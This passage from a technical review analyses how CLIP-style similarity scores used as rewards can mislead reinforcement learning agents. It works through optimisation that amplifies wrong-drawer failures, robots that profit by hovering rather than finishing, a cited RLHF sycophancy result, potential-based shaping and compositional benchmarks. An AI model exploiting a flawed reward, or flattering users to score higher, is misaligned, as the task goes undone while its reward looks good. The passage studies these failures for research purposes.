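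Both drawers are strongly associated with the caption. The logarithms of their association ratios are 7.8 and 6.7, so at a temperature of 0.01 the ideal cosines differ by only 0.011. If nobody had made the mistake, $r_{\text{upper}}$ would be zero and the ideal encoder would push the wrong drawer as far from the caption as it could. The association ratio can therefore reflect the decisive detail, but only as precisely as people recorded it in the captions.

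Uchiyama and colleagues used the ratio in a way that fits this reading. They trained new CLIP models on about 12 million captioned images, giving more weight to images that an existing CLIP model associated with a prompt such as "A photo of pets". They describe this as weighting images by their relevance to the subject, and the score worked for that purpose. Partway through training, the pet model's F1 (a measure of classification accuracy) was 3 to 7 points higher than that of a model trained without the weights.

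Uesaka and colleagues explain why association also works for naming what is in a picture. They prove that an encoder with the ideal score supports a nearly optimal classifier, provided that the captions for each label carry little information about the picture beyond the label. "A photo of a dog" and "an example of a dog" roughly meet this condition. Many robot tasks are harder because the label has to specify which of several similar objects moved and how far.

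### Why random batches rarely teach the decisive detail

The ideal score describes the end point of perfect training. How strongly real training pushes towards it depends on the mismatched pairs, or negatives, that the network sees. The loss can be rewritten as

$$L=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{k=2}^{N}\exp\big((s_k-s_1)/\tau\big)\Big)$$

Suppose the caption "the middle drawer is open" has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own picture and 0.10 with each of three random pictures, of a beach, a dog and a football match. At a temperature of 0.01, each random picture adds about $\exp(-20)\approx 2\times10^{-9}$ to the loss, for a total of about $6\times10^{-9}$. The encoder has almost nothing left to learn from this batch, even if it can't tell one drawer from another.

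Now add a picture of the same scene with the upper drawer open, also at 0.30. This is a hard negative, a mismatched pair that shares the topic of the true pair and differs in one decisive detail. It contributes $\exp(0)=1$, and the loss rises to about $\ln 2=0.69$. The encoder gives each drawer picture a probability of one half, and training now pushes their scores apart. (If the caption were just "an open drawer", both pictures would fit it equally well and no encoder could do better than $\ln 2$ on average.)

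CLIP's actual batches had 32,768 pairs, and more negatives raise the loss. But if all 32,767 negatives scored 0.10, the loss would still be only 0.00007. In practice some negatives score higher, and a single one at 0.25 adds more to the loss than 32,767 at 0.10. To teach the detail, the batch would still have to contain a hard negative, such as the other drawer. If one pair in a million is a hard negative for a given caption, a random batch includes one about 3% of the time. Van den Oord and colleagues show that the ideal score doesn't depend on the number of negatives, so with unlimited data and training, random batches would eventually teach the detail. With finite training, the signal for learning it is weak and competes with everything else the encoder could improve.

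"Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding" includes a speech experiment that shows how the choice of negatives affects what an encoder learns. A network was trained to pick out the true continuation of a recording from among false ones, the negatives. A simple classifier was then used to identify speech sounds from the network's embeddings. It was right 57.3% of the time when the negatives came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker, and 65.2% when they came from within the same recording. Mixed speakers probably gave the lowest score because the network could often find the continuation by voice alone, without learning much about the sounds.

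### Geometric limits of cosine spaces

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that better data can't solve the problem because the geometry of the embedding space prevents it. They say an ideal space must represent four things: which objects are in a picture, which attribute belongs to which object, where the objects are, and negation. They claim to prove that a space that represents the first can't represent any of the others.

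Their proof assumes a simplified world in which all embeddings have length 1, there are at most as many object concepts as dimensions, no two concepts overlap, and each concept has one representative picture and one text. The encoders are oracles that put every input in the best available place. They reason that if no ideal space exists even in this world, none can exist in the real one.

The argument about attributes starts with the embedding of a picture of two objects. This embedding should lie close to those of both objects and far from all others, and the best place for it is the sum of the two object embeddings, scaled to length 1. An attribute adds a small step in its own direction, so "red car" is roughly "car" plus a little "red". A red car with a black ball and a black car with a red ball are then both the sum of car, ball, red and black, so the two pictures get the same embedding.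 By this argument, a picture with the middle drawer open and the upper one closed would get the same embedding as one with the upper drawer open and the middle one closed.

For negation, Kang and colleagues spread $M$ concepts as evenly as possible, so that every two have a cosine of $-1/(M-1)$. "Not chair" should be far from "chair" and close to everything else, and the best place for it is exactly opposite "chair". But then

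$$\cos(\text{not chair},\,\text{not penguin})=\cos(\text{chair},\,\text{penguin})=-\tfrac{1}{M-1}$$

$$\cos(\text{not chair},\,\text{penguin})=+\tfrac{1}{M-1}$$

Many pictures contain neither a chair nor a penguin, so the two negated texts should be closer to each other than "chair" and "penguin" are. They aren't, which violates part of the fourth condition.

The proof establishes less than it claims, because it replaces the conditions with a stricter demand. The conditions are inequalities, such as "this cosine must be larger than that one", and many arrangements can satisfy them. The proof considers only the arrangement that maximises a certain sum of similarities. Negation has a simple counterexample. Place "not $x$" at $-0.6x+0.8n$, where $n$ is one extra direction shared by all negated texts and at right angles to the concepts. There is room for it, because $M$ evenly spread concepts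 take up only $M-1$ dimensions. With five concepts the cosines are:

| Pair | "Not $x$" opposite $x$ | With a shared negation direction |
|---|---|---|
| chair, not chair | −1 | −0.60 |
| chair, penguin | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| not chair, penguin | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| not chair, not penguin | −0.25 | 0.55 |

The last column meets all three of their requirements for negation.

The same objection applies to attributes. The relevant condition requires only that the two car-and-ball pictures have a cosine below 1, and moving them slightly apart achieves this without breaking the other inequalities. Kang and colleagues tested random disturbances and found that the cosine stayed near 1, but a small gap may be enough. If the two pictures' embeddings each move by a tenth of their length in opposite directions, and the captions move with them, the right caption scores 1 and the wrong one 0.98. At a temperature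 of 0.01, this gap gives odds of about 7 to 1 for the right caption.

The argument works better as a description of what ordinary training favours. Training with random negatives mostly rewards an encoder for placing a picture near its objects and away from everything else, which is roughly the sum that the proof maximises. Kang and colleagues also found signs of this summing in real CLIP embeddings. The more labelled objects a photo contained, the lower its cosine with any one of their names. Beyond six to eight objects, the names were about as close to images of random noise as to the photo itself. A similarity reward may therefore work poorly in a cluttered kitchen, even when the instruction names a single object.

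### Cosines that depend on arbitrary scaling

Another objection is that a cosine may not be well defined. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple recommender models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings. In one common version, training can stretch a dimension for all the items and shrink it by the same factor for all the users. This changes the cosines between items without changing the predictions.

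Suppose a model places two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user at (2, 1). The user's dot products with the items are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Tripling the items' first coordinate and dividing their second by three, while doing the reverse to the user, moves the items to (3, 1/3) and (3, −1/3) and the user to (2/3, 3). The dot products are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the items is 0.98. Because the dot products are the same, the data give no reason to prefer either cosine. Steck and colleagues show that another common way of training the same model determines the scaling, and they suggest training on the cosine itself to avoid the problem.

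CLIP already scales every embedding to length 1 before computing the training loss, as Bouhsine (2026) points out in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*. A stretch like the one above would generally break this constraint. (Bouhsine's proof overlooks special cases in which some stretch keeps every length at 1, but these disappear when there are many items in varied directions.) Scaling the embeddings after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions. The result of Steck and colleagues is therefore a serious warning for encoders trained on raw dot products, but only weak evidence against CLIP. CLIP's cosine is well defined, but it can still be a poor measure of correctness because it estimates association.

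### A signal that the score barely uses

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that simple linear classifiers can read which attribute belongs to which object from CLIP's image embeddings and from its text embeddings. The failure arises when the cosine compares an image with a text, and a linear transformation of the text embeddings recovers much of the information lost in that comparison. This conflicts with Kang and colleagues' attribute argument, which implies that the embeddings don't contain the pairing, and with their prediction that no such re-projection would work. When they trained a scorer on finished embeddings, it did stay near chance, but they tested it on spatial position, so the two results may both be right.

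*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of failure for negation. CLIP detects objects well, with an AUROC of 0.88 for prompts that name an object, meaning that a random photo with the object outscores one without it 88% of the time. But it ranks photos in nearly the same order when the prompt negates the object ("no person" instead of "a person"), with an average rank correlation of 0.94 across objects. In Kang and colleagues' lemma, by contrast, a negated text lies opposite the original. Association is a plausible reason for CLIP's similar rankings, since people seldom mention an absent object unless the picture has something to do with it.

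To locate the problem, Alshehri and colleagues split a text embedding into two parts. One part is a combination of the embeddings of the objects named, and the remainder is at right angles to them:

$$\mathbf{t}=\mathbf{t}_{\text{objects}}+\mathbf{t}_{\text{rest}},\qquad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}=\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_{\text{objects}}+\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the image embedding. Any effect of "no" beyond reweighting the objects has to come from the remainder. With invented numbers, a photo with a person might score 0.27 on the object part of "no person" and −0.015 on the remainder, for a total of 0.255. An empty street might score 0.16 and +0.015, for a total of 0.175. The remainder is correctly higher for the empty street, but the photo with the person still gets the higher total because the two images differ much more on the object part.

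For single negations, the full score ranks a photo without the object above one with it only 12% of the time, while the remainder alone does so 68% of the time. When the researchers multiplied the remainder by increasingly large factors, the combined score's success rate rose to about 66%. They conclude that the encoder represents negation but the dot product hardly uses it.

This conclusion doesn't hold for every case they tested. For "neither A nor B", the remainder alone is right only 17% of the time, so amplifying it can't help, because the text embedding points the wrong way. Even for single negations, 68% is a weak signal. Their experiments also cover only logical words applied to one or two objects, so they don't show whether CLIP's embeddings of two similar drawers contain a usable difference. If they do, a developer may only need to compute the score in a new way; otherwise, the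 encoder needs different training.

### Pairing states with what follows them

The dot product can also estimate something much closer to task success if the training pairs are different. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses an agent's own recordings instead of captioned pictures. Each pair combines a state and the action the agent took in it with a second state. In a true pair, the second state comes from later in the same recording, after a random delay that is more often short than long. In a mismatched pair, it is a later state from a random point in the data. The network learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

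The ideal score is again the logarithm of an association ratio, but the association is now between an action and its consequences. If $f^*$ is the ideal inner product for state $s$, action $a$ and goal state $g$, then

$$\exp f^*(s,a,g)=\frac{p(g\text{ later}\mid s,a)}{p(g)}=\frac{Q_g(s,a)}{p(g)}$$

The numerator is the probability that a later state, drawn with the same random delay, is the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this probability equals the Q-function (the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$) when the reward at each step is proportional to the probability of reaching the goal at the next step. Because $p(g)$ is the same for every action, the agent can ignore it and choose the action with the highest score.

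Suppose the goal state, with the middle drawer open, makes up 5% of all later states in a robot's recordings. Its share rises to 40% after the robot pulls the middle handle and falls to 2% after the robot pulls the upper one. Dividing by 5% gives ratios of 8 and 0.4, and the ideal scores are their natural logarithms, 2.1 and −0.9. The two actions may look almost identical on camera, but their scores differ because they lead to different results. The negatives are also more useful than CLIP's, because a random state from recordings made in one kitchen will often show the same kitchen with another drawer open. This provides hard negatives without anyone having to construct them.

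CLIP and this method both train two encoders whose dot product separates true pairs from mismatched ones. CLIP's score measures relevance while this method's measures progress towards a goal, mainly because they train on different kinds of pairs. Their losses also differ somewhat. If this method instead trained the network to pick the true later state from a list, as in one-way InfoNCE, the score could include an arbitrary term for each state and action, which would cancel during training but could distort the comparison between actions. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023), a related method, estimates this term from additional mismatched pairs.

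The score estimates how often the goal followed under the mixture of policies that produced the recordings, so it can underrate an action that would lead to the goal more often under a better policy. The proof that repeated training improves the policy assumes a finite table of states and actions, an ideal score, and a filtering step that the researchers left out of their main experiments because it sometimes hurt performance. When the agent had only camera images, its success rate stayed below 50% on two difficult tasks, pushing an object and moving one between bins, although none of the methods they compared it with made any progress on them. The method also needs recordings of actions and their outcomes. Its goals are states, so something else must translate an instruction such as "open the middle drawer" into a state first.

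## Why optimisation increases on-topic failures

Suppose an encoder always scores the right drawer above the wrong one, but only slightly. For one widely used form of training, researchers can calculate the best policy under that score. This policy often produces more on-topic failures than before training, as well as more successes.

### The best policy under a penalty for change

Developers often start from a policy that already has some skill, such as a pretrained language model, and penalise it for moving away from its initial behaviour. Let $x$ be a complete attempt or answer, $r(x)$ its reward, and $\pi_0(x)$ and $\pi(x)$ the probabilities that the initial and the trained policy produce it. Training then tries to maximise

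$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The smaller $\beta$ is, the lighter the penalty and the stronger the optimisation.

Without a KL penalty, the reward-maximising policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If that output is an on-topic failure, the policy produces only that failure.

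With the penalty, the best policy is the initial one with every behaviour reweighted by an exponential factor:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(x)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\ln Z$, and putting this into $J$ leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi^*(x)}$$

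The first term is the same for every policy. The sum is another KL divergence, so $J$ is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the initial policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. For a similarity reward, this evidence has a definite meaning. The ideal score $s$ of a CLIP-type encoder makes $e^{s/\tau}$ proportional to $p(t\mid x)$, the probability that people would put the words $t$ next to the picture $x$. If the reward is this score for the last frame, and $\beta$ happens to equal the temperature $\tau$, then

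$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,p(t\mid x)$$

The trained policy behaves as the initial policy does in the attempts whose results a person would have captioned with the instruction. In the earlier caption example, a quarter of the captions that read "the middle drawer is open" belonged to pictures of the upper drawer. If the initial policy opens each of these drawers in 15% of its attempts and neither in the rest, training on the ideal score would raise the rate of opening the middle drawer to 75% and the upper drawer to 25%. Opening the upper drawer, an on-topic failure, would therefore become more common even if the encoder had no training error.

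### Which outcomes grow

Luo and colleagues apply the formula to whole classes of outcome. If an outcome $c$ makes up a share $p_0(c)$ of the initial policy's attempts, its share after optimisation is

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{M_c}{M}$$

where $M_c$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the initial attempts with that outcome, and $M$ is the average over all initial attempts. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, so

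$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left(1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's mean reward and $\bar r$ is the mean over all attempts. Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if it scores lower than success.

Take an initial policy that produces 70% off-topic failures scoring 0.20, 15% on-topic failures scoring 0.60 and 15% successes scoring 0.65. The mean reward is 0.3275, which both on-topic failures and successes exceed. The formula gives these shares:

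| Outcome | Score | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic failure | 0.20 | 70% | 60% | 22% | 3% | under 1% |
| On-topic failure | 0.60 | 15% | 19% | 34% | 37% | 27% |
| Success | 0.65 | 15% | 20% | 44% | 60% | 73% |

At $\beta=0.2$, success has nearly tripled and on-topic failures have more than doubled, both replacing off-topic failures. A developer who tracked only the success rate would see steady improvement. The reward would also pass an accuracy test with an AUROC of 1, because every success outscores every failure. But if on-topic failures had scored 0.20 like the other failures, the same optimisation would have raised success to 63% and cut on-topic failures to 7%.

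As optimisation gets stronger and $\beta$ falls, the average reward rises. Once the average passes 0.60, at a $\beta$ of about 0.12, on-topic failures begin to decline from their peak of 37%. They don't fall back to their original 15% until $\beta$ is about 0.03, because their reward is only 0.05 lower than that of successes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the same condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a study of language models that agree with a user's false belief. They show that the change in any behaviour's frequency depends on its covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the initial policy's answers. Under weak optimisation, a behaviour with initial share $p$ changes by about

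$$p\,(1-p)\,\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{\beta}$$

where the two means are for answers with and without the behaviour. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.13 for a behaviour that makes up 15% of answers and 0.01 for one that makes up 1%. A rare on-topic failure thus grows slowly at first, even if its score is high.

The comparison with the overall mean assumes that an on-topic failure can replace any other attempt, which isn't always true. For example, a robot that always opens one of two drawers can only learn which one to choose. If it starts by choosing each drawer half the time, the mean score is 0.625, halfway between 0.65 for the right drawer and 0.60 for the wrong one. The wrong drawer scores below this mean, so its share of attempts falls from 50% to 44% at $\beta=0.2$. Both drawers score the same as before, but there are no lower-scoring failures to pull the mean below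 the wrong drawer's score. Luo and colleagues' stacking robot has the same constraint, since it chooses a cube by position and a wrong stack takes the place of a right one.

### When optimisation is strong

If the two scores are swapped, so that on-topic failures get 0.65 and successes 0.60, success rises from 15% to 34% at $\beta=0.2$ and 37% at $\beta=0.1$. It then falls to 27% at $\beta=0.05$, where on-topic failures reach 73%. Early in training the developer sees success more than double, because there are still many off-topic failures to replace. Later, on-topic failures also replace successes. The developer gets little warning of this from the AUROC, which is 70/85, or 0.82, because successes still outscore all the off-topic failures, and these are 70 of every 85 failures.

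Luo and colleagues describe these patterns as two regimes of one process. In the first, successes and on-topic failures both become more common as low-scoring attempts become rarer. In the second, strong optimisation moves the policy towards the attempts with the very highest scores, and the success rate falls if those attempts are on-topic failures.

Average scores can be misleading in the second regime. Suppose all successes score 0.65, while 90% of on-topic failures score 0.50 and the remaining 10% score 0.95, perhaps because the wrong drawer faces the camera. The failures' mean score is 0.545, well below that of successes. The success rate rises from 15% to 42% at $\beta=0.2$, but drops to 31% at $\beta=0.1$ and 2% at $\beta=0.05$, because the exponential factor gives nearly all the weight to the few highest scores as $\beta$ shrinks. Shapira and colleagues also warn that rare answers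 with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of change as optimisation gets stronger.

Optimisation can have this effect without any training. In best-of-$N$ selection, a system produces $N$ attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. With the original scores, it keeps an on-topic failure only when no attempt succeeds and at least one is on topic. The probability of this is $0.85^N-0.70^N$, which is 28% for four attempts and 7% for sixteen. If on-topic failures score higher than successes, the system keeps an on-topic failure 48% of the time with four attempts and 93% with sixteen, and it keeps a success only 28% and 7% of the time. Unlike the exponential formula, this calculation depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling the reward wouldn't help.

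These figures describe an ideal optimum, which real training only approximates. Under the exponential formula, a behaviour that the initial policy never produces can't appear, but a real policy can learn new movements. The formula also assumes that the policy can freely choose any complete attempt, although chance and the limits of the network restrict the choice. Luo and colleagues therefore call the formula a first-order description of training a full robot policy. Its predictions about wrong-object failures still held in all nine of their full training studies.

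### Rewards that accumulate

The calculations above give each attempt a single reward. Many similarity rewards pay at every step, which can make it profitable not to finish.

Suppose a robot's task is to open the middle drawer, and its reward at each step is the frame's similarity score: 0.27 with all drawers closed, 0.29 with the upper drawer open, and 0.30 with the middle drawer open. Attempts last 200 steps but end early if the robot succeeds. A robot that hovers by the closed drawer for all 200 steps collects 200 × 0.27 = 54. One that opens the upper drawer at step 100 and stays there collects 56. One that opens the middle drawer at step 100 collects only about 27, because the attempt ends there. The encoder ranks the frames correctly, but the robot that completes the task collects about half as much reward as either of the others.

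Discounting reduces the advantage of hovering but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering is worth 23.4 and finishing 17.1. The incentive to hover depends on the attempt ending early when the robot succeeds. If the robot could stay by the open drawer until step 200, it would collect about 57 without discounting. Giving the reward once per attempt, as Sontakke and colleagues do, avoids the problem, as does ending the attempt at the first reward.

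This problem predates similarity-based rewards. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle by rewarding it for riding towards a goal, without punishing it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in a lecture called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the case to a few states in a row. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each forward move adds a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back gives 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that does this for long enough collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

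### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the *Policy invariance under reward transformations* paper that gave the lecture its title, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add to a task. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds this reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

For the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each state (and no discounting) gives +3 for a forward move and −3 for a backward one. Going back and forth now reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the bonus. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the extra reward around any closed loop must add up to zero.

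Over a whole attempt, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 once the attempt is over, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, whatever the agent did in between. From any given starting state, the returns of all policies shift by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other transformation, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. No other transformation is therefore safe for a designer who knows nothing more about the environment.

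A similarity score can serve as the potential. In the drawer example without discounting, the totals are then:

| Behaviour | Similarity at every step | Similarity as potential | Potential plus 1 for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers for 200 steps | 54 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Opens the upper drawer at step 100 and stays | 56 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Opens the middle drawer at step 100 | 27 | −0.27 | 0.73 |

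The shaping reward removes the incentive to hover, but on its own it gives the agent no reason to open the right drawer. Under the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, and if that reward is always zero, every policy is equally good. The agent therefore also needs a true task reward, such as 1 for opening the middle drawer. Developers often turn to similarity because they have no coded test of success, so they may have no way to supply this reward.

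The change-in-score reward of Fan and colleagues is close to potential-based shaping, but it keeps the final score instead of setting it to 0. An agent with only this reward would earn 0.03 for the middle drawer, 0.02 for the upper one and nothing for hovering. The agent has a reason to act without a separate task reward, but it's again optimising similarity, and the guarantee of potential-based shaping no longer applies.

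Many reinforcement learning programs keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values are raised by the potential. If the potential is based on similarity, then similarity acts as a first guess that experience corrects. A good guess can save a lot of training, but the agent needs a task reward to learn which guesses were wrong.

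The theorem does not guarantee fast learning. A potential that is high near the upper drawer can still send the agent there for a long time before task rewards correct its behaviour. Müller and Kudenko (2025) find that the benefit of shaping also depends on the initial Q-values and the size of the task rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase this benefit. The theorem also requires the potential to be a function of the state, so a score for a video of the whole attempt qualifies only if the state includes the attempt's history.

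### Overestimates and underestimates of progress

A similarity reward can also miss real progress, which is a false negative. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Their agents follow a written walkthrough one instruction at a time. The task itself gives a reward of 1 at the final goal and nothing before it, and similarity rewards provide feedback along the way.

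They first explain why correct intermediate rewards help, by modelling learning without them as a random walk through the possible settings of the policy network. Covering a distance $D$ this way takes about $D^2$ steps, so a distance of 100 takes about 10,000. Intermediate rewards that divide this distance into ten stretches of 10 reduce the total to about 1,000. By the same arithmetic, if one reward is missing and two stretches merge into one of length 20, the total rises to about 1,200. This assumes that the intermediate points lie roughly on the way to the goal.

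Huang and colleagues analyse false positives with a framework that Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan published in 2021. They treat the reward as a guess $h(s)$ at $V^*(s)$, the return that an optimal agent would still collect from state $s$. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent 100 steps from the goal has a true value of 0.37. If it gets a high similarity score without completing the current instruction, the guess may be 0.61, the value for an agent only 50 steps away. This is an overestimate because the agent will have to go back and redo the instruction.

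Errors in $h$ account for part of the gap between the trained policy $\pi$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$. This part, the bias, has an upper bound:

$$\text{Bias}\le(1-\lambda)\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

The agent relies more on $h$ when $\lambda$, a number from 0 to 1, is small. $\tilde V^*$ is the optimal value in the task with the added rewards. Underestimates increase the first sum, which covers the states that an optimal policy visits. Overestimates increase the second, which covers the states that the trained policy visits. The trained policy favours states with a high $h$, so it may encounter more and more overestimates. Huang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop.

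If $h$ is "pessimistic", the second sum can't be positive and only the first is left. Pessimism means that $h(s)$ never exceeds the best one-step lookahead value, which adds the next reward to the discounted $h$ of the next state. Huang and colleagues prove that a single overestimate violates this condition, even if $h$ is not too high at any of the states that follow.

The difference in which states count is a good reason to worry more about overestimates, but the formal argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. Underestimates also loosen the bound because they increase the first sum, while overestimates reduce it. Underestimates can break pessimism too. Suppose a state is worth 0.9 and $h$ puts it at 0.5. If $h$ wrongly puts every next state at 0, looking ahead gives 0, which is less than 0.5. Huang and colleagues' formula for $h$ multiplies $V^*$ by a factor between 0 and 1, so it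 can never produce an overestimate. The step from false positives to overestimates therefore depends on their informal argument about the remaining steps.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no closed-form bound for the case of overestimates. They assume that certain states show whether the agent has fulfilled an instruction, and admit that some readers may find this assumption too strong. They also lack a rigorous extension to rewards that depend on the agent's history. They note that their framework doesn't guarantee the original task's best policy as rigorously as potential-based shaping does. Gradually raising $\lambda$ to 1 can fix this, but the method has worked in experiments without that step, and they can't explain why. Their appendix keeps an older convergence proof, marked as deprecated after a reviewer found problems with it. They chose long tasks with very sparse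 rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and they accept that credit for partly correct behaviour can sometimes help an agent explore.

The exponential formula supports a similar asymmetry between false positives and false negatives, with fewer assumptions. Suppose the reward is either 1 or 0, and the initial policy succeeds 15% of the time and opens the wrong drawer 15% of the time. If the reward misses a third of the ways to succeed, strong optimisation still raises the success rate towards 100% by favouring the ways that are rewarded. If it rewards every success but also a third of the ways to open the wrong drawer, the success rate can't rise above 15/(15 + 5) = 75%, because optimisation doesn't change the relative probabilities of behaviours with equal rewards. False negatives are worse only when they cover every way the policy can succeed, because training then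 has no success to reinforce.

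## Tests that change one detail and keep the topic

A developer can check, without training an agent, whether an encoder scores the wrong drawer as highly as the right one. The developer compares the scores for two cases that share a subject but differ in one detail, such as two photos of the same chest with different drawers open. If the scores are nearly the same, they can't separate success from this on-topic failure. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem because most of their wrong answers are off topic, and an encoder that measures only topical relevance will reject those.

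### Scoring a matched pair

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a scoring scheme that several later tests share. Four experts wrote 400 pairs of captions, with the same words in a different order in each pair. In one pair, for example, the first caption describes a tree in a shopping cart and the second a shopping cart in a tree. Each caption has its own photo. An encoder scores the similarity of both captions to both photos, which gives four scores per pair, two for correct matches and two for incorrect ones.

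The text score is the share of pairs in which both photos score higher with their own caption than with the other one. The image score is the share in which both captions score higher with their own photo. The group score is the share that pass both tests. Random scores would pass the text test 25% of the time, and the image test equally often, because each test involves two independent comparisons. They would pass the group test 16.7% of the time, because both correct matches must score higher than both incorrect ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders of four scores.

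The image score most closely resembles a typical similarity reward, which compares different behaviours with one instruction. The text score is closer to the reward of Baumli and colleagues, which compares one frame with several instructions.

Many encoders score far below chance on these tests. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Call the captions and photos A and B, and write $s_{AB}$ for the score of caption A with photo B. Any four scores can then take this form:

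$$s_{AA}=m+a+p+k,\quad s_{AB}=m+a,\quad s_{BA}=m+p,\quad s_{BB}=m+k$$

Here $a$ is the average advantage of caption A over caption B, $p$ is the average advantage of photo A over photo B, and $k$ is the average advantage of a true pairing over a false one. The pair passes the text test only if $k>|a|$, and the image test only if $k>|p|$.

Suppose a true pairing adds 0.01 to the score, but photo A scores 0.03 higher than photo B on average, perhaps because its objects are larger. The decisive detail shifts the encoder's score in the right direction, but the pair still fails. A fixed bias toward one caption or photo can therefore push the group score below chance, even if the encoder doesn't generally score false pairings higher than true ones. In a reward, the same bias would favour the same drawer under opposite instructions.

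A failed pair shows that the score can't separate two particular cases, but not whether an agent would find and exploit that weakness. That depends on whether the agent can produce the wrong case, how often it does so early in training, and what its other attempts score. Passing doesn't guarantee good training results either, because these tests measure only which score is higher, and the margin also affects what optimisation reinforces.

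### Word order and relations

Thrush and colleagues asked at least ten crowd workers about each combination of photo and caption in Winoground, and the workers' answers gave a group score of 85.5%. CLIP scored 8.0% and the best model they tested scored 14.5%, so all the models were below chance. CLIP's text score was 30.75% and its image score was 10.5%, so it did worse at choosing the right photo for a caption, which is the task that matters most for rewards. Its image score was zero on a small set of pairs in which both photos came from the same series, usually with the same people and a similar background. These pairs are the closest thing in Winoground to two frames from one robot's camera.

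Some of the failures have other causes. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual or nearly ungrammatical text. The experts also searched for each photo separately, so the photos in a pair differ in much more than the relation in the caption.

Encoders newer than those tested in 2022 still haven't solved Winoground. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) ran 22 encoders on it and several other tests. The best Winoground group score was 15.2%, from the largest version they tested of Google's SigLIP 2, released in 2025. This is twice the 7.5% they measured for CLIP, but still no better than chance.

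In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues published ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), which keeps the photo and changes only the caption, for example by swapping two objects or shuffling the words. They concluded that encoders treat captions much like bags of words, largely ignoring word order. One would expect this from contrastive training with random negatives.

A program can easily produce many altered captions, but some can be identified as false from the text alone. For example, a language model can choose "a man is holding a cup" over "a cup is holding a man" without seeing the photo. Hsieh and colleagues found that earlier tests had this flaw, so they built SugarCrepe (2023) with more fluent false captions and filtered them to remove clues in the text. An encoder has to score the true caption above one false caption, so chance is 50%. In Delisle and Perona's run, CLIP got 78.6% and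 the large SigLIP 2 got 84.3%.

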